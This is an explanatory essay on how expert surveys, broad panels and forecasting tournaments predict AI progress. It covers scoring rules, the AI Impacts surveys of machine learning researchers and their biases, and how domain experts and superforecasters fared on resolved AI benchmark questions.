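# Topic-specific expert surveys, broad expert panels and forecasting platforms on AI questions

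## Three ways to ask about the future of AI, and how answers are scored

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) are predictions, usually with a date or a probability, of what AI systems will be able to do, how widely people will use them and what good or harm will follow. Governments, companies and research funders use these forecasts to plan. Some forecasters extend a measured trend, such as the growth of computing power. Many others rely on judgement, so it matters a good deal whose judgement they collect.

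The answers can differ widely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field for the research organisation RAND, found that prediction markets put artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people) in the 2030s, while the latest large survey of AI researchers gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task. Different definitions explain part of that gap, and the rest could come from who answered and how they did so.

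### Who answers

One question about the future of AI is when a system will match a top team of virologists on a test of working out why laboratory experiments failed.

In a topic-specific survey, the organisers question people who work on the subject. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a survey of 46 experts in biosecurity and biology. The institute, which studies forecasting methods, recruited them from the faculty of top-ranked molecular biology laboratories, the members of an engineering biology consortium, attendees of major workshops on AI and biosecurity, and researchers at think tanks. Of the 46, 27 claimed expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and the rest in one of them. A survey like this is small, and its answers are not updated unless someone runs another round.

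A broad expert panel draws on experts from across AI or several related fields, most of whom do not work on the topic of any given question. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 highly cited computer scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. The organisers sought people whom policymakers would be most likely to consult, so they selected for standing rather than past accuracy. Members have answered monthly surveys since June 2025, taking a median of 44 minutes per survey and giving written reasons for their answers. Other broad panels meet only once. A question about the virology test would fall outside the work of nearly all the panel's members, but some would know better than any virologist how fast language models were improving, which also affects the answer.

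Anyone can choose to answer questions on a forecasting platform. On Metaculus, a public site, users post probabilities and the site combines them. On a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if the event happens. Participants can revise a forecast within minutes of a new model's release, which surveys don't allow. Some platforms also pay a core group of forecasters. The RAND Forecasting Initiative, for example, recruits "Pro Forecasters" from its own users for their accuracy and pays each the same monthly rate for ten hours of forecasting.

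Superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accurate forecasting, take part alongside all three instruments. Murphy and colleagues use the word for people who finished in the top 2% for accuracy in a given year of a forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, or who later did very well on the open site Good Judgment Open. The virology study included 22 superforecasters as a comparison group.

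Incentives to be accurate also differ. A market trader gains or loses money on the outcome. A forecaster paid a flat fee earns the same amount however accurate the forecast is, so only conscience or pride encourages accuracy, although a platform that picks its paid forecasters by their record gives its users another reason to be accurate. Nobody can score the answers to a survey about 2040 until that year, when few respondents will remember what they wrote.

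### Settling a question

A forecast can be right or wrong only if the question resolves, meaning that a known outcome settles it under rules fixed in advance. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, hold that a forecasting target is usually worthless unless it is well specified and can be evaluated unambiguously. Their favourite example of success is a modest forecast from 1995, in the first edition of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook. Russell and Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965 and, by extending the line, correctly predicted that a program would reach the level of the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Most other forecasters of AI progress did badly, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues suspect this was because they kept predicting "machine intelligence", which had no accepted measure.

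Like the chess example, the virology question named a test and a human benchmark, in this case the best of five teams of virologists. Most respondents expected AI to match that team after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 did so by April 2025.

One such surprise is weak evidence of how good the respondents are. Someone who gave the event a 10% chance may be an excellent forecaster, since events with a 10% chance do sometimes happen. Judging forecasters takes many resolved questions, and Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

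### Scoring probabilities

The two qualities that matter in a set of probability forecasts are calibration and discrimination. A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as their probabilities imply. For example, about 70% of the events they give a 70% probability should happen. A forecaster discriminates well if they give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not.

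The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, measures both at once. For N yes-or-no questions it is

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

where pᵢ is the probability given to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and somebody who says 50% to everything scores 0.25.

Suppose three people forecast the same 20 events, of which 8 happen. Anna gives every event a 40% chance. Ben sorts the events into two groups of ten. He gives each event in the first group a 70% chance, and 7 of them happen. He gives each event in the second group a 10% chance, and 1 of them happens. Carla uses the same two groups but says 100% for the first and 0% for the second.

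| Forecaster | Probabilities given | Calibrated? | Discriminates? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 40% for all 20 | Yes | No | 0.24 |
| Ben | 70% for ten, 10% for ten | Yes | Yes | 0.15 |
| Carla | 100% for ten, 0% for ten | No | Yes | 0.20 |

Anna's score is (8 × 0.6² + 12 × 0.4²) / 20 = 0.24. Her forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but they don't help anyone decide which of the 20 events to prepare for, because they give only the base rate, the overall frequency of such events. The base rate is still useful, since many people get it wrong. Ben and Carla have the same information about the events, but Carla's score is 0.05 worse because she overstates it.

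Each forecaster's Brier score is 0.24, the score of anyone who knows only the base rate, minus 0.09 for sorting the events, plus a penalty for miscalibration, which is zero for Ben and 0.05 for Carla. The starting figure of 0.24 depends on the questions, not on the forecaster. Events that almost never happen produce low scores for everybody, so comparing the Brier scores of specialists and generalists makes sense only where both answered the same questions.

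The score is also "proper", meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. If Ben believes an event has probability q and states p, his expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest when p equals q. A prize can remove this incentive. Witkowski et al. (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, warn that contests with a single winner can push forecasters to take big risks instead of reporting honestly. Carla's style does worse than Ben's on average, but in a lucky year she scores close to zero and no honest rival can beat her. Someone like Carla will often win a large contest, so one first place on a leaderboard is weaker evidence of skill than several good years in a row.

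Many AI questions ask for a quantity or a date, and forecasters answer with quantiles, typically the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. A forecaster's 25th percentile is the value they think the outcome has a one-in-four chance of falling below. Murphy and colleagues report a median forecast of 18% for the share of US work hours that generative AI will assist in 2030, with a typical expert's 25th percentile at 9%. If forecasters are well calibrated, a quarter of outcomes across many questions should fall below their 25th percentiles.

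The usual penalty for a quantile forecast is the pinball loss. For a 25th percentile, the loss is 0.25 for each unit the outcome lands above the forecast and 0.75 for each unit it lands below. If the true share in 2030 were 30%, the forecast of 9% would have a loss of 0.25 × 21 = 5.25; if it were 5%, the loss would be 0.75 × 4 = 3. With these weights, a forecaster minimizes the expected loss by stating the true 25th percentile. For the median, the weights are equal, and the loss is half the distance between forecast and outcome. Averaging the losses over the quantiles gives one number per question.

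If a quarter of a panel's members give medians below some figure, that shows how much the members disagree with one another. Readers often mistake it for a measure of how unsure each member is, but Murphy and colleagues caution that bands based on such medians are not confidence intervals.

### Knowing a subject and forecasting it

A person can know a subject well without being good at forecasting, and vice versa. A virologist, for example, can know exactly why a cell culture died and still be poor at estimating the probability of next year's events. Even when a profession as a whole knows a great deal, one member's forecast may not be very useful. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, 208 academic experts forecast the effects of 15 treatments in an experiment. Their average forecast correlated at 0.77 with the actual results, but 96% of the forecasters did worse than that average.

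Shanteau (1992) argued in *Competence in experts* that the quality of expert judgement depends partly on the task, and that psychologists had looked too much at the expert and too little at the task. Research on clinical psychologists had found flawed decisions, while a separate line of research on physicists had found mastery. Shanteau thought each was right about the people it studied, because the tasks differed. His review found skill among livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots and chess masters, and poor performance among stockbrokers, court judges and intelligence analysts.

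Kahneman, a psychologist known for work on human error, and Klein, a psychologist known for studies of firefighters and nurses, came from opposite camps but largely agreed in 2009 on what intuitive expertise requires. According to their paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, the environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, and the person must have had the chance to learn them through long practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback. A fire commander who senses that a floor is about to give way meets both requirements, while an expert who forecasts politics decades ahead meets neither. Kahneman and Klein cite Philip Tetlock's finding that highly educated specialists did no better at such forecasts than untrained newspaper readers. An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether either requirement is met. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, likewise require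 a predictable task and immediate, accurate feedback.

Kahneman and Klein's most useful idea for forecasting AI is fractionated expertise, which means that professionals are skilled at some of their tasks and not at others, and find it hard to tell which are which. Auditors may be good with accounts receivable but much weaker on signs of fraud, and weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition, but the idea also applies to forecasters who build models and check them against data.

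AI researchers seem to get good feedback on some questions about AI and little or none on others. A researcher who trains models learns within days or weeks whether an idea worked, and Sarma and colleagues say that the scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the resources used to train it, have real predictive value. So we might trust such a person on whether a given method will improve a given score this year. We have less reason to trust them on the date of human-level AI, because it is a single event that nobody has seen and feedback will come too late to learn from. Forecasts of benchmark results one to three years out fall in between. Feedback on them does arrive, but only a researcher who wrote down a probability at the start learns from it, and probably few do. The virologists were in a still weaker position, because they had excellent feedback on laboratory work but none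 on how fast language models would improve.

### Ninety-five predictions

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Armstrong and Sotala applied this literature to forecasts of when human-level AI would arrive. They listed the features of a task that help or hurt experts and found that predicting AI timelines had nearly all the features that hurt. They also reduced 95 published predictions, dating back to the 1950s, to a single year each. Experts' predictions commonly differed by fifty years. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts added nothing. Of the 62 predictions they labelled expert, 21 placed AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 labelled non-expert, and 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern.

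People still repeat that conclusion, but it rests on a spreadsheet error. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* traces the error to a column that recorded how a prediction was reached, such as by "expert authority" or a causal model. Armstrong and Sotala had read it as recording who was an expert. Some people, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, were therefore counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala agree that this was an error. When Armstrong sorted the data again by type of predictor, the groups did differ. The share of predictions that put AGI 10 to 25 years away was 54% among AGI researchers, 47% among futurists, 27% among other AI researchers and 13% among everyone else. The data are very thin, and although they show which groups were more optimistic, they don't show which were more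 accurate.

Experts still disagree widely after the correction, which is evidence against their accuracy, since they cannot all be close. The clustering is weaker evidence. A guess of 15 to 25 years made in 2012 points to 2027–2037, which is roughly what prediction markets now forecast. Published predictions are also a skewed sample. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* identifies two likely biases towards early dates: optimists are more likely to become AI experts, and optimistic predictions are more likely to be published. A survey that invites a whole field removes the bias from publication but not the one from career choice.

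### Two expectations about specialists

There is good reason to expect specialists to forecast more accurately than generalists, because they know things others don't, such as unpublished results and which laboratory obstacles are as serious as they sound. If this knowledge is what matters, specialists should do better on questions within their own topic, and their lead should shrink as the facts become public or the questions move into other fields.

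The rival expectation is that specialists' errors should lean in one direction, and that superforecasters with a few days' reading should do as well or better. The reasoning is that specialists choose a subject partly because they think it important or close to success, and hardly any of them have had their probabilities scored. The virology question doesn't fit either account well. The people who knew the laboratory work best gave dates that were years too late, although a field that worries about AI might have been expected to err on the early side. The superforecasters made the same mistake.

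## The AI Impacts surveys of machine learning researchers

AI Impacts, a research group, has asked machine learning researchers almost the same questions four times since 2016. The respondents are specialists in machine learning, but they forecast tasks ranging from folding laundry to proving theorems, and few of them work on any given task. The series therefore falls between a topic-specific survey and a broad expert panel. It is also old enough that some of its forecasts have resolved.

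### Who gets an invitation

Katja Grace, who leads the series, and her co-authors write to every author they can reach who published at certain venues in a given year, without judging who counts as an expert. For the first round, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), they contacted 1,634 authors from the 2015 meetings of NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML, two of the leading machine learning conferences. The 2022 round drew on the same two conferences. In 2023 the team added four venues, including two conferences with a wider range of AI topics, and 2,778 people responded. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes that round as the largest survey of its kind.

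The last two columns of the table give the year when the combined forecast reaches a 50% chance that machines can do all tasks, or all occupations, better and more cheaply than people.

| Round | Responses | Response rate | All tasks | All occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May–June 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 |
| June–August 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2059 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
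| December 2024 | 2,052 (1,580 analysed) | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

The figures for the last round come from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 answers and removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. It published the results in September 2026, when the answers were 21 months old. The 2047 median that Sarma and colleagues cite comes from the 2023 round.

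In eight years, researchers' expected wait for machines that can do every task fell from 45 years to 18. The forecast date moved 19 years earlier, and 12 of those years came between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. The larger pool of venues might explain some of that jump, although respondents from the new pool gave similar answers on existential risk, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods.

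A 2017 survey by Toby Walsh offers a partial check on the sample. Walsh asked a broad range of AI and robotics experts an almost identical question about machines doing all tasks. The median date for a 50% chance was 2061 among the AI experts and 2065 among the roboticists. Grace and colleagues give 2057 as the comparable figure for their respondents, so the choice of field made little difference.

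Zhang and colleagues ran a follow-up survey in 2019, within the six-year gap in the table, and published it in 2022. They reworded or altered many of the questions, as AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) points out. Answers in this series depend heavily on wording, so a difference between the 2019 forecast dates and the others could come from the new wording alone. The survey therefore can't show whether opinion moved between 2016 and 2019, though it is useful as a second look at the same profession.

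### Two questions that should have one answer

AI Impacts asks some respondents when "high-level machine intelligence" will exist, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It tells them to consider feasibility rather than adoption, and to ignore tasks such as jury service, where being human is an inherent advantage. It asks other respondents to forecast "full automation of labor", the date when, for any occupation, someone could build machines that do the work better and more cheaply than humans.

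An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. The forecast date for automating every occupation should therefore be no later than the date for every task, but it was 77 years later in 2016 and still 56 years later in the 2024 round. The 2016 respondents were also inconsistent about their own job. They expected machines to do every task, presumably including AI research, within 45 years, but their median forecast for the automation of AI research ranged from 80 to 124 years, depending on where they had studied.

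Scott Alexander argues in his *Asterisk* magazine essay *Through a Glass Darkly* that many respondents had never thought about human-level AI in these terms, and that small changes in wording have large effects on people without a settled view. He adds that the question about all occupations comes after a list of specific ones. Trying to imagine a robot surgeon just beforehand may make respondents more sceptical, though this is a guess. Portfolio reports that the survey team does not know why the gap is so large.

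A second framing effect comes from the format of the answer. AI Impacts asks half of the respondents in how many years an event will have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened. It asks the other half for the chance that the event will happen within 10, 20 and 40 years (50 years for occupations). In principle the two formats pick out points on the same curve. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, lists the raw answers from the 2023 round, and these are the medians:

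| Event | Years until a 50% chance | Chance within 20 years | Chance at the longest horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 20 | 30% | 50% within 40 years |
| All occupations | 70 | 2% | 10% within 50 years |

Respondents asked to name a year put a 50% chance of AI being able to do all tasks 20 years away, while those asked for a probability gave only 30% at 20 years and did not reach 50% until 40 years. AI Impacts assigns the question formats at random, so differences between the two groups are very unlikely to explain the gap. Changing the format moved the date by about 20 years, more than the headline date has moved since 2016.

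Grace and colleagues found the same kind of gap in all their prediction questions in 2016. They knew of no clear guidance on which format gives more accurate forecasts, so they averaged the two. AI Impacts has kept both formats and nearly identical wording in every round since. The direction of change is therefore more trustworthy than any single date, because a bias that stays constant between rounds doesn't affect the comparison.

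### From three numbers to a date

Nobody in the survey draws a probability curve. A respondent gives three points, for example a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. The team turns these into a curve by fitting a gamma distribution, a family of smooth curves that start at zero on the day of the survey and rise towards 100%. Two numbers fix the shape of each curve. For respondent i, the team chooses the two numbers that minimize

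Σⱼ (pⱼ − Fᵢ(tⱼ))²

where pⱼ is the probability the respondent attached to tⱼ years, and Fᵢ(t) is the fitted probability that the event has happened within t years. The team then averages the heights of all N curves at every point in time:

F(t) = (1/N) × Σᵢ Fᵢ(t)

The headline date is the year when F(t) reaches 50%. It need not be close to what a typical respondent wrote down.

Tom Adamczewski reanalyzed the 2023 data to see how much these choices matter. A curve with only two adjustable numbers can't generally pass through three points. He found that when the fit is poor, the method tends to match two of the points and miss the third. One respondent gave an event a 90% chance of happening within 150 years, but the fitted curve put the chance at 99.98%. But when Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that pass through all three points, the combined result barely changed.

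The choice between mean and median makes more difference. A few respondents who expect full automation soon pull the mean curve up in the early years, and a few who think it may never happen hold it down for centuries. The mean curve for all occupations does not reach 80% until 2843. On the chance of automating all occupations by 2080 or 2100, respondents' answers cluster near zero and near certainty, so an average in the middle matches almost nobody's answer. The median curve starts lower and ends higher, which makes the group look more confident.

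Another candidate is the geometric mean of odds, which gives more weight to extreme forecasts. If two people say 1% and 10%, the ordinary mean is 5.5% and the geometric mean of odds is about 3.2%. If the first person says 0.1% instead, the ordinary mean falls only to 5.05%, but the geometric mean of odds falls to 1.0%. The method fails on these data because many fitted curves are indistinguishable from 0 or 1 in a given year, and such values force the result to 0 or 1. Adamczewski settled on the median, though he has very low confidence that it improves on the mean.

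He also merged the questions on tasks and occupations into one forecast:

| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks, mean of gamma curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Tasks and occupations together, median of flexible curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

Both rows use the same survey, but the even-odds date is 26 years later in the second. Most of that difference probably comes from including the occupations question, which newspapers and commentators have quoted far less often than the other question. Whether to include it depends on whether the two questions are about the same thing. If they are, quoting only the earlier date is selective. Adamczewski would prefer that people quote two points on the curve and the spread of opinion instead of a single year. The middle half of respondents gave automation by 2048 anywhere from a 1%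 to a 60% chance.

### How the milestones turned out

Nobody can score the date for high-level machine intelligence yet, but the 2016 round also asked about 32 narrower milestones. The combined forecast gave 20 of them at least even odds within ten years. Alexander graded the list in 2023 and judged the respondents "just right". By his count, they had dated six milestones too early and six too late. They expected AI to be able to win the World Series of Poker in 2019 and to write a high-school history essay in 2023, and he graded both as exactly on time. The outcome fell outside the range they were 90% sure of only once, when AI failed to beat the best human players at the video game Angry Birds as they had expected.

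That verdict is less certain than it looks. Two of the six milestones that arrived early in Alexander's table for the 2016 survey, transcribing accented speech and building a 3D model from a video, are listed as not yet reached in his table for the 2022 survey. The essay forecast was exactly right only under one reading of the answers. Alexander seems to have used the median year that respondents named, whereas the combined curve of Grace and colleagues, which includes the people who answered in probabilities, put the essay in 2026. Of the 32 medians he lists, 15 fall in 2026, exactly ten years after the survey, and people tend to say ten years when they think something is hard but doable.

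The forecasts in the 2022 round were much worse. Nine of its milestones had happened by the time Alexander graded them, all earlier than the median forecast, and respondents had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening so soon. Some had already happened when the survey went out. For example, the program Pluribus beat a World Series of Poker champion in 2019, but the median respondent in 2022 expected this in 2027. Respondents may have assumed that none of the milestones had happened yet. That doesn't explain their forecasts for the five milestones that ChatGPT met three months after the survey closed, which they had placed between four and ten years away.

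A single product settled all of those five, so they are closer to one surprise than to five, and nine misses out of nine overstates how bad the forecasts were. More worryingly, the order in which the 2022 respondents expected milestones to be reached had a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 with the actual order. Forecasts that get the overall pace wrong can still be useful for ranking what comes first, but these were hardly any use for that either.

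Alexander suspects that much the same profession did so well in 2016 and so badly in 2022 because respondents choose a number of years that sounds reasonable and add it to the current year. If they did this perfectly, every forecast would have moved six years later between the two rounds, whereas if they held stable views about dates, none would have moved. The median milestone moved three years later, halfway between the two. On this account, the 2016 respondents may have been lucky in when Grace surveyed them, because "five to ten years" was about right for a medium-hard problem then but badly wrong in 2022, when language models were about to solve several such problems.

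The 2023 grading also came too early to settle how accurate the 2016 forecasts were. Nine of the milestones that Alexander marked as open had a median date of 2026, so they fall due only this year. Forecasts with distant dates can be wrong only by being too late, and early grading misses most of these errors. They are most likely in mathematics. In 2016 the median date for proving theorems fit for a top journal was 2066, and for matching the best competitors in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest, it was 2051. By 2022 respondents had moved these dates to 2037 and 2027, so by the field's own later view the 2016 forecasts were decades too late.

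### The people who do not answer

Between 79% and 90% of invited researchers don't respond. If those who worry about AI are more likely to answer, the results will overstate how worried researchers are. This is the usual objection to the survey's best-known figure, the median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, which was 5% in 2023 and 10% in the 2024 round.

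Grace and colleagues tested for non-response bias in 2016 by looking up public records of respondents and of 399 randomly chosen non-respondents. The two groups differed only slightly in citation counts, seniority, gender and country of origin. The gaps were larger in 2023, when women responded at about 66% of the overall rate and people with a first degree from Asia at 84%. Respondents educated in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence sooner and gave higher risk figures, so correcting for their underrepresentation would make the survey's forecasts earlier and its risk figures higher.

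Such checks can't detect a difference of opinion between two people with the same career, which AI Impacts addresses separately. Its 2023 invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress. Extinction first came up on the third page of questions, and 95% of the people who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit because of the topic. The best evidence comes from respondents who said they had thought little or very little about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. They are unlikely to have taken part out of concern about AI risk, and their median estimate was also 5%.

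This is a good reply to the charge that committed worriers produced the result. It is weaker against milder forms of the objection, which could still imply a large error. In the 2024 round, 51% of respondents to the risk questions gave at least a 10% chance of such a catastrophe. If people with that view were twice as likely to respond as everyone else, their true share of the field would be much lower, but still about 34%.

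The reply also deals mainly with risk, not with the dates. For the dates, the more serious gap may be in who is on the mailing list. Portfolio reports that the survey team thinks its sample underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies publish less and less at the six venues. AI Impacts pays people $50 and sends reminders, but that cannot bring in researchers who are not on the list. Researchers at the leading companies see new systems months before anyone else, which could make their dates more accurate than the rest of the sample's.

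### Asking a whole field about one corner of it

The 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents, but each saw only some of the questions. Most questions went to between 5% and 50% of respondents, and in 2016 some milestones had as few as 24 answers. At 5%, about 139 people receive a question. If one in twenty of them works on the subject, about seven specialists answer it, far fewer than the 46 who took part in the much smaller biosecurity survey. Because AI Impacts picks the 139 at random, they are a fair sample of machine learning authors but a poor sample of people who know the topic.

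We can't tell whether the few specialists did better, because the milestone averages pool all respondents. The questions ChatGPT settled were about language, and researchers who trained language models may have seen it coming while people who worked on computer vision or robot arms did not. On the general question of when machines would do all tasks, neither citation count nor seniority predicted a respondent's forecast in the 2016 data. The region where respondents had taken their first degree did predict it, with a combined forecast of 30 years for those who had studied in Asia and 74 years for those who had studied in North America. Differences in technical knowledge seem unlikely to explain this gap, especially as many of those who had studied in Asia now worked elsewhere.

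On a narrow subject such as virology, machine learning researchers can contribute only a view of how fast AI is improving, and the 2022 survey shows that even this view can be weak over a few months. They are a better source on what their own profession believes. Before these surveys, people often said that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk. Checking that claim only requires knowing what researchers think, whether or not they are right. AI Impacts recommends treating the forecasts themselves as rough estimates that need more careful analysis.

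## The 2022 tournament of domain experts and superforecasters

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It asked domain experts and superforecasters the same questions, had them debate for several months, and promised to pay them for accuracy. Some of the AI questions have since resolved, so this is one of the few chances to compare the two groups' AI forecasts with what happened.

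### The claim that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts

Earlier research gave good reason to trust the superforecasters. In 2011, Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers entered a team of online volunteers in IARPA's four-year forecasting tournament. They put their superforecasters in teams and, according to *Asking Better Questions* (2023), won easily, even against intelligence analysts. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) gives Brier scores of 0.146 for the superforecasters' combined forecasts and 0.195 for those of regular forecasters.

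In the best-known version of the result, superforecasters were 30% more accurate than analysts who could read classified material. The number became public when someone leaked it to newspaper columnist David Ignatius. The intelligence agencies never denied it, but outsiders can't fully check it because much of the underlying data is still classified.

Even if the 30% figure is right, it is weak evidence about how superforecasters compare with domain experts. The analysts forecast on an internal prediction market that only people with a security clearance could join, while the volunteers' forecasts were combined in a well-weighted pool. Markets with few traders tend to do worse than such pools, so part of the 30% may come from the method of combining forecasts. It is also unclear how many of the analysts were forecasting on their own subject, because they chose their own questions. A specialist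 in the politics of the Horn of Africa could have forecast the price of the rouble.

It was also unclear whether skill at one kind of question carries over to another. Superforecasters earned their reputation by forecasting elections, protests and commodity prices, mostly no more than a year or two ahead. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, a few months before the tournament, that forecasting tournaments are badly suited to existential risk because feedback is slow and short-run proxies for long-run events are hard to find.

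### Four months of forecasting and argument

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament from June to October 2022, with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on it, according to Matt Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which uses the forecasts to assess whether faster science is worth the danger.

In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Rodriguez and Harris (2024) interviewed Karger, an economist and one of the tournament's organisers. He says that about 500 people applied and that research assistants then judged who was an expert in what. He describes the resulting group as in many ways a convenience sample. The experts most worried about these risks may have been too busy working on them to take part. Three superforecasters turned him down because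 they thought the experts were wrong and the questions would be no fun.

The tournament had four stages:

1. Each participant forecast alone.
2. Participants joined teams of their own kind, experts with experts and superforecasters with superforecasters, and revised their forecasts.
3. The organisers merged the teams, so that experts and superforecasters had to argue with each other, and everyone revised again.
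4. Each team saw the forecasts of the other teams and could revise a last time.

At every stage participants also wrote down their reasons, which came to more than five million words.

Everyone answered a core set of questions about catastrophe and extinction, plus a random subset of 45 shorter-term questions. Clancy counts 59 questions in all. The institute counts 172, apparently because many questions covered several dates, such as 2024, 2030 and 2050.

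For the short-run questions, the organisers set money aside to pay bonuses in 2024 and 2030 under a proper scoring rule. That can't work for a question about 2100, since the prospect of ten dollars at the end of the century would change few people's answers today. On those questions, participants first gave their own view without a reward. They then made a meta-prediction, a forecast of what other superforecasters and experts would say, which the organisers rewarded for accuracy.

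The organisers had some evidence for this method. In an earlier experiment, Karger and his co-authors divided 1,500 members of the public into three groups and asked them to forecast short-run questions. One group had no incentive, one earned money for accuracy, and one earned money for predicting what superforecasters would say. The two groups with incentives did about equally well, and both beat the group without one. But superforecasters are good at short-run questions. If the target group is wrong about 2100, the method rewards people for repeating its errors.

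Participants could also win cash for explanations their teammates found useful. This may have had mixed success, since some participants complained afterwards that many of their teammates put in little effort.

### Four AI results

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group assigned to the outcome on four AI questions. Three are about language-model benchmarks: MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from dozens of academic subjects) and QuALITY (reading-comprehension questions about long texts). The fourth was when an AI system would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school students. An AI system did so in July 2025.

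| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

The benchmark percentages appear to be the probabilities that forecasters gave to a score at least as high as the one a model reached. If so, a well-calibrated forecaster should average about 50% over many such questions, because outcomes should land above the median forecast as often as below it. The experts gave about 30% on the three benchmarks and the superforecasters about 12%. Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off.

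One question the forecasters got wrong asked how much a developer would spend on computing for the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024. The superforecasters' median was $35 million. Karger gives the experts' median as about $65 million, while Rose Hadshar, who compared the tournament's forecasts with a model of AI timelines, gives $60 million. Epoch, which tracks trends in AI, estimated that spending had already reached $60 million in 2023. In 2024, Karger expected both medians to prove too low, with the superforecasters' further off.

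Teams argued that training costs had stayed at around $10 million for years, that technology companies were cutting back and that developers were running short of text to train on. One superforecaster recalled that many of the others saw recent progress as the same kind of hype that had led to disappointment before. These views were reasonable enough when the forecasts closed in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

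The experts had started much higher on the spending question and came down during the tournament, apparently moving away from the truth. Karger says the data can't be used to tell whether arguing with superforecasters made the experts less accurate in general, because too few participants gave both a first and a final forecast on the short-run questions.

Few of the participants were AI specialists. The organisers recruited more experts on AI than on climate change, roughly in line with the number of questions on each, but the 80 experts also had to cover biology, nuclear weapons and existential risk in general. In a survey at the end of the tournament, 78 superforecasters answered the questions about AI risk, compared with 21 to 23 AI experts. Even fewer AI experts probably forecast any one benchmark, since participants had to answer only some of the short-run questions. Hadshar pooled all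 the experts for her comparison because so few AI specialists had answered the questions on spending and algorithms. About a third of that pool worked in other fields altogether.

The institute sometimes uses "domain experts" to mean all 80 experts and sometimes only those forecasting within their own field. If the percentages in the table come from AI specialists alone, they are based on perhaps one or two dozen people. If they come from all the experts, they partly reflect what specialists in climate or nuclear weapons thought about language models.

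### Sixty-five to one, or two and a half to one

The last column of the table gives likelihood ratios: the probability the experts gave to what happened, divided by the probability the superforecasters gave. A likelihood ratio tells us how far to shift our trust from one group to the other:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Because of the superforecasters' record, someone might start out thinking their picture of AI progress is twice as likely to be right as the experts', which puts the odds in favor of the experts at 1 to 2. The MATH result multiplies those odds by 2.3, to 1.15 to 1, so this person would now lean very slightly towards the experts.

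If the four questions were independent, the ratios would multiply:

2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7 ≈ 65

The same person would end up with odds of more than 30 to 1 in favour of the experts, which is close to certainty for most purposes.

But the questions weren't independent. A superforecaster who learned the MATH score in advance would have raised their forecast for MMLU a lot. The same general-purpose language models produced high scores on all three benchmarks, and progress on competition problems helped make Olympiad gold possible. Anyone who underestimated how fast these models would improve would therefore be too low on all four questions.

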